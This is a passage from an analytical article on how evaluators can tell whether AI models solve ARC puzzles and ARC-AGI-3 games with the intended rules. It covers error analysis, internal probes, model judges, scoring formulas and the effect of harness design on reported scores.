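Children under nine often copied grids, but older children and adults rarely did. People also made many concept errors, while the models made very few and mostly copied or combined grids. Some models did arithmetic on the colour numbers, subtracting teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2).

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models failed to grasp the underlying concepts. That is plausible for these models, which date from 2023 and early 2024 and averaged only 12% on the harder puzzles, but we can infer little from it about current models. The raters also agreed on only 75% of the answers before discussing them, and the museum was noisy, with some parents helping their children.

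Two of the harder puzzles had two valid answers, and the researchers accepted both. A solver could reach one answer using the idea of inside and outside, and the other by deleting certain rows or columns. Of the 141 valid answers from people, 115 (82%) followed the inside-outside idea, compared with one of the seven from models. Seven answers are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the design is clever because accepting both answers lets the solver's choice indicate which rule it prefers, whereas accepting only one would make the ambiguity a flaw.

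Mistakes can also point to a specific rule. LeGris and colleagues describe a task in which the answer is a framed pattern from the input grid, possibly rotated or reflected. The solver has to pick the one orientation, out of eight, that agrees with the isolated coloured cells around the frame. Two of the most common wrong answers match the output of programs that always mirror the pattern or always turn it by 180 degrees. People who gave these answers may have noticed that the pattern changes orientation without working out what determines the change.

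But a single mistake seldom shows which rule produced it. LeGris and colleagues found programs that reproduced some of the wrong grids people gave. They found a median of two different programs per grid, and at least four for a quarter of the grids. Studying mistakes also misses the case that worries evaluators most, in which a model produces the right grid using an unintended rule.

### Looking inside the model

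An evaluator with access to a model's internal workings can look for the rule there. The network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* represents each task as a list of 512 numbers. Training on a new task's demonstrations normally adjusts these numbers together with the network's other 18 million parameters, and the numbers often stay close to their random starting values. Deliège and colleagues instead adjusted only the 512 numbers.

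One test used artificial tasks built from 15 known rules. A simple classifier given only the numbers identified the right rule for all 150 new tasks. Its accuracy was only 11.3% after normal training, and chance was 6.7%. On ConceptARC, where the rules are more varied, a classifier picked the right concept out of 16 for 60.6% of the tasks.

This readable version got only 13.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks right on the first attempt, while the normal version got 48.8%. The normal version does almost as well when the researchers freeze the 512 numbers at random values, so it can evidently solve tasks without storing the rule there. The classifier's success shows what a network can represent when its design forces it to, but a network without that constraint may work differently.

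Similar methods exist for language models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* describes how Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal state. Before the model had written any reasoning, these classifiers predicted whether it would use a hint. They were as accurate as a second model that read the full reasoning afterwards. But detecting a known hint is much easier than identifying an unknown rule, and outsiders can't inspect the internal state of most commercial models.

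### Using a model as the judge

The ConceptARC researchers labelled rules for 12 combinations of model and setting. With 480 test inputs each, that comes to 5,760 answers. At one minute per answer, a first reading alone would take 96 hours. The researchers say this approach would be hard to scale up, that they know of no algorithm that could do the labelling, and that reliable AI judges are an important goal.

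How well a model would judge ARC rules is uncertain. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to decide whether explanations were faithful. One used Claude Sonnet as a judge and rated 69.7% of the explanations as faithful, while the other combined text patterns with a different model and rated 82.6% as faithful. A study that used only one method would not have revealed this disagreement. In *PotARCin*, models also had trouble rejecting plausible wrong answers from people, which is similar to what a judge of rules has to do.

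ARCANA shows how much judgement the work requires. Chen and colleagues asked people to describe in a sentence what each task reminded them of, and asked models for an analogy in half of their attempts. One researcher marked all the descriptions, so there is no measure of agreement between markers. A description counted as correct if it captured the core of the rule, so "cat" and "little devil" could both be right for the same task. Unclear cases counted as wrong.

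Among people, the correlation between a right analogy and a right grid was 0.39. Chen and colleagues explain that someone who has found the right analogy still has to work out the details and draw the grid without mistakes. The gap was much wider for some models:

| Model | Tasks with a correct analogy | Tasks solved when asked for an analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.5% | 37.3% |
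| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14.5% | 11.0% |

Gemini recognised far more of the analogies than GPT-5.2 but solved half as many tasks. A solver can recognise a pulley without knowing how far each weight moves. Gemini also often repeated certain explanations. It mentioned gravity in 59 of the 200 tasks, sometimes when it was irrelevant, while people's descriptions used the word only seven times. A lenient judge could easily give credit for such an explanation.

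An evaluator can make the judge's job easier by having a program test whether each rule fits the demonstrations, once someone has turned the rule into code. The judge then only has to decide whether a fitting rule expresses the designer's idea. People can label a random sample of the fitting rules to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

### One task from start to finish

In one ConceptARC task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave this rule, but Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest objects. In one run, o3 proposed removing every object of the smallest size.

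Asking for the rules and labelling them gives a provisional result. The raters labelled the first rule as intended, Gemini's as unintended and o3's as incorrect. Turning the rules into programs would confirm that o3's rule is incorrect, because its program would fail on at least one demonstration. The other two programs would pass on every demonstration, so this test can't show which of those two rules a model follows.

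For that, the evaluator needs a new test input. Suppose it has a red 3 by 3 square at the top, a single blue cell in the middle and a green bar of two cells at the bottom:

| Rule | Objects removed | Objects left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top and bottom objects | Red and green | Blue |
| Remove the two smallest objects | Blue and green | Red |
| Remove every object of the smallest size | Blue | Red and green |

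Each rule leaves a different object in the grid. The evaluator should give the model this input several times, because models change their rules between runs, and should not ask for a rule, because asking may affect the answer. If Gemini left only the red square in most runs, that would be strong evidence that it selects by size. If it usually left the blue cell, its written rule was probably a poor description of what it does. A grid with the blue cell in the wrong place would suggest a mistake in applying the rule.

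The methods differ in what they cost and what they can miss:

| Method | Main cost | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in words | A person reads every rule, and a second person checks | The idea the model describes | A different rule behind the grid |
| Rule against grid | A person applies every rule by hand | Slips and false descriptions | Other rules that give the same grid |
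| Program | One more request per task, and a source of new examples | Whether a rule works on hundreds of grids | A different rule used for drawing the grid |
| Separating inputs | Design time for each task, and a few more requests | Which of the listed rules fits the model's behaviour | Rules that nobody listed |
| Mistakes | A person or program sorts every wrong grid | What a failed attempt got right | Unintended rules behind right grids |
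| Model as judge | One request per rule, and a sample for people to check | Patterns across thousands of rules | Mistakes the judge makes consistently |

Requests to a model are usually the cheap part of the evaluation. Chen and colleagues spent an average of $11.84 per task on GPT-5.2, or about a dollar for each of its twelve attempts. At that price, running all 480 ConceptARC inputs three times would cost about $1,400, and probably less because the tasks are simpler. A person would need several working days to read the resulting 1,440 rules. An evaluator with a small budget could collect rules for every task, have a model sort them, and have people work only on the rules it flags as possibly unintended, designing inputs that distinguish them from the intended rules.

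## Games with no stated goal: misreadings in ARC-AGI-3

In a static ARC puzzle, the solver knows it has to produce the output grid for the test input. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, instead consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both what its moves do and what the goal is. A model can fully understand the controls and still lose because it is pursuing the wrong goal.

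### How a game works

ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games in which nothing changes until the player acts. Each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something is moving, and picks one action. The player can press one of five keys, undo, or click a cell, but each game allows only some of these actions.

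Every game has at least six levels, and a level ends when the player meets a win condition that nobody has explained. The designers leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They identify the games by codes such as ls20 because a descriptive name could reveal the goal. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that a program choosing actions at random sometimes wins it. ARC Prize checks that random play can't win the later levels within a million steps.

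A finished level is like a demonstration in a static task. The player learns that the final position met the win condition, but not which feature of the position mattered. Suppose a level ends when a square piece lies on a square outline and a round piece on a round one. The goal could be to match the shapes, or just to put a piece on every outline. The player can distinguish these goals only in a level that allows a piece to be placed on an outline of a different shape.

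Unlike someone solving a static puzzle, the player can test its ideas by trying them. But each test takes actions, and using more actions lowers the score.

### How the score works

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes, a, with a human baseline, h. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each completed level:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

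An unfinished level scores zero. The level scores s₁ to sₙ then combine into a game score, with later levels counting for more:

game score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + ... + n × sₙ) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

A game's score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. A model that finishes only the first four of five levels therefore gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it plays. The overall score is the average of all the game scores.

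The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if an even number of players did). ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's action count, but changed this after finding a level where one unlucky early choice made the shortest route impossible. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15 so that one slow level wouldn't pull down the score for an otherwise excellent game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores.

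Scores are hard to interpret when they are low because the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that finishes every level of every game scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as humans, and about 7.8% if it takes 3.6 times as many. A model that plays as efficiently as people but rarely gets beyond the first level or two could also score about 7.8%.

The Decoder cautioned when ARC-AGI-3 launched that the test doesn't measure people and machines on the same scale. For one thing, reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model can try any number of moves internally without losing points. People can think ahead too, but the human testers had neither a scratch pad nor a computer to simulate the game.

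The testers were 458 members of the public, who played each game only once. Every game that ARC Prize kept was finished by at least two of them, which is why it describes the test as 100% solvable by humans. As with ARC-AGI-2, this figure describes the group as a whole. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

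### What two models made of the games

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize then tested two newer models on unpublished games, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why they scored so low, it studied 160 replays of the same models on the public games and described the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game. They then had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, step by step, and checked the findings by hand. They didn't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so the study is more useful for understanding how models misread games than for estimating how often they do.

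The most common failure was identifying an action's effect but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. Opus had identified a key that rotated the bucket by its fourth step, and had observed another key pour or dip paint by its sixth. But it never combined these actions into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored 0%. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

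Opus came closer in cn04. By step 23 it had correctly worked out that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but it lost this idea before winning anything. It tried instead to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following what it took to be a progress indicator in the top row.

In other cases, the models mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, although ls20 is about what ARC Prize calls "key combinations". It scored 0%. The models also compared various games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. Such a comparison does more harm than a wrong guess about one key, because it brings in a full set of rules and a goal, and the model uses its actions to test things that don't exist in the game.

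### A level won with the wrong theory

The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. A click presumably switches control to the other character, which could look much the same on the grid, and the first level was easy enough to finish with either interpretation.

The second level required matching shapes and pushing things around. Opus's earlier win had seemed to support its wrong theory of the game, so it now tried to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

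The program correctly recorded the first level as complete, since Opus had met the win condition. But the win doesn't prove that Opus understood the game, just as a correct ARC grid doesn't prove that a solver used the intended rule. Unlike ARC, ARC-AGI-3 continues the game, and the next level is effectively a new test input on which the true mechanics and the misreading lead to different results.

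ARC Prize's check with random play can't prevent such wins on later levels either. It rules out pure luck, but Opus wasn't pressing keys at random. A player with a systematic but mistaken theory can win where random play fails, as long as the theory predicts that level well enough.

The weights limit how much the score falls. Since ka59 has seven levels, the first accounts for only 1/28 of the game score. Opus got 2.04% on the game, so it scored about 57% on the first level, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions.

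In ar25, by contrast, Opus understood by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it finished the first level. On the second level it discovered that the player can move the mirror's axis, but only at step 227, and it then invented rules about punching holes. Its score for the game was 0.15%. Since the game has eight levels, this means Opus scored only about 5% on the first, where it used more than four times as many actions as the human baseline. Its first-level score in ka59, where its theory was wrong, was roughly ten times as high, so efficiency on a single level is weak evidence of whether a player has understood it.

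People can get stuck in the same place. Ten testers played ka59. Seven finished the first level, and two of those seven never finished the second. Nobody recorded their theories of the game, so they may have understood it but found the second level hard.

ARC Prize also found that the two models tended to fail differently. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including right ones, but didn't commit to them. In ar25, it noticed the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

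The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test. ARC Prize had to run it in a separate mode that asked for more explicit descriptions of the game, and asking for an explanation can change how a model plays. More importantly, both models played under conditions that made it hard to remember what they had already worked out.

### The dispute over harnesses

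To play a game, a language model needs a *harness*, the software that passes it each grid, stores its notes and sends its actions back to the game. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the lower scores to two features of ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell.

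OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which means summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

This makes the replay study harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 moved from Tetris to Frogger to Pong, as one would expect of a player that has to work out the game again at every turn. ARC Prize attributed this to difficulty forming a theory, but the model may have repeatedly formed one and lost it. Forgetting explains Opus's mistakes in ka59 less well, because Opus kept a false theory for too long. Even there, a short note could have preserved the theory after the harness dropped the grids that might have corrected it.

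ARC Prize kept its standard harness but added a second one, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. In September it tested OpenAI's next model on games it doesn't publish, and reported the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best results were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Four of the six reasoning settings show how much the difference varied:

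| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Dropped reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the last row, Astra had reasoning switched off and should have had little private thinking to lose, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. Much of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled a long history. With the standard harness, Astra also did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, perhaps because a model that can think privately puts less into the notes that the harness keeps.

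ARC Prize argues for keeping the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every model the same minimal interface, so companies can't gain an advantage through their own software. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with such a harness. In its view, the adapter measures something different, which is how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

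Identical conditions don't affect all models equally, though, as the latest results show. Faisal gives the standard scores from ARC Prize's announcement of 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize lists 100.00%, 97.72% and 97.46% for these models in its results table, without naming the harness. The first and last figures match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so Claude's 97.72% is almost certainly an adapter score too. Claude leads by 11 points with the standard harness and trails GPT-6.2 slightly with the adapter. Someone choosing between the two would need to know whether the software they plan to use keeps the model's reasoning.

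Comparisons over time can also mix harnesses. The foundation's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second evidently from the adapter. With the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. Keeping reasoning and adding compaction brought GPT-5.6 to 38.3% on the public games, while Astra came close to 100% with similar help on games it hadn't seen. The adapter preserves the model's own work and contains no game rules, so it can only help a model that has worked something out.

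The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers who set the baseline didn't forget their reasoning after every move. But the standard harness has an advantage for studying how a model interprets a game, because everything the model carries forward is visible. With the adapter, part of that information is in a record that even ARC Prize can't inspect.

### What a low score leaves open

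A score of 7.8% with the standard harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't understand the games. The model may have understood them slowly, or understood them and then forgotten. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example, because developers have run it on the public games with three different harnesses. It scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes the third, Schema, which is designed to make a model work like a physicist. The model decides which objects matter, writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against the moves so far, and plans with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way. It got a second try, at a higher reasoning effort, on any game where it scored below 80, and the better result counted. That probably raised the score somewhat,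 but it can't account for most of an 80-point difference.

So the same model could discover the rules of nearly all these games when the harness made it write them down and check them. Whether it deserves full credit is debatable, because testing a theory against the evidence is part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure, and Schema requires that testing instead of leaving the model to decide to do it.

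The 2026 competition provides similar evidence from smaller systems that ran offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents try short series of actions and record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. Recording the rejected hypotheses matters because a model that forgets why it abandoned one may well return to it.

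A model may also fail because it has trouble reading a large grid. To address this, *DiG-bench* (2026) remade five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of grids. But the remakes couldn't be exact because some of the puzzles are spatial, so a difference in score between the two versions could come from changes to the puzzle as well as from the easier format.

### Astra's written rules

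Astra keeps notes in a shorthand it makes up for each game. ARC Prize published several examples from s5i5, a game where the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate mechanisms. One note is a plan: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 8 and 10 are colour numbers, but Astra uses them only as names for the mechanisms, unlike the models that sorted colours by number in ConceptARC. Another note lists which cell to click for each operation, such as (49,18) to rotate.

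These notes are better evidence of how Astra understood the game than an explanation written afterward would be. The standard harness discards the reasoning between moves, so a player that relied on a quite different theory would have to reconstruct it each time without help from its notes. The notes show no sign of Breakout, and they describe objects and what can be done to them, as a person probably would.

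The published examples of Astra's notes cover the state of the game, the controls and the next steps, but not the goal. ARC Prize chose them for their precision, so they may not be typical. An evaluator could tell from these notes how Astra thought the mechanisms worked, but would have to infer from its plans what it was trying to achieve.

Astra's efficiency is further evidence that it understood the games. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Wrong predictions waste actions, so a player who misunderstood the game would be unlikely to stay this efficient through the later levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had originally expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they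 could finish.

Astra's rules are easiest to check when it can write code. ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. An evaluator can read such programs and run them on positions Astra never encountered.

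That last step is still necessary, because a program that has predicted every move so far can be wrong about the next level. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, welcomes Astra's symbolic models of the games but calls their robustness the key question. A score of 99.9% shows they were robust on the levels in the test. Finding out whether Astra had the designer's rules or others that happened to work would require extra levels where the two sets of rules lead to different results, such as a version of s5i5 with two mechanisms of the same colour.
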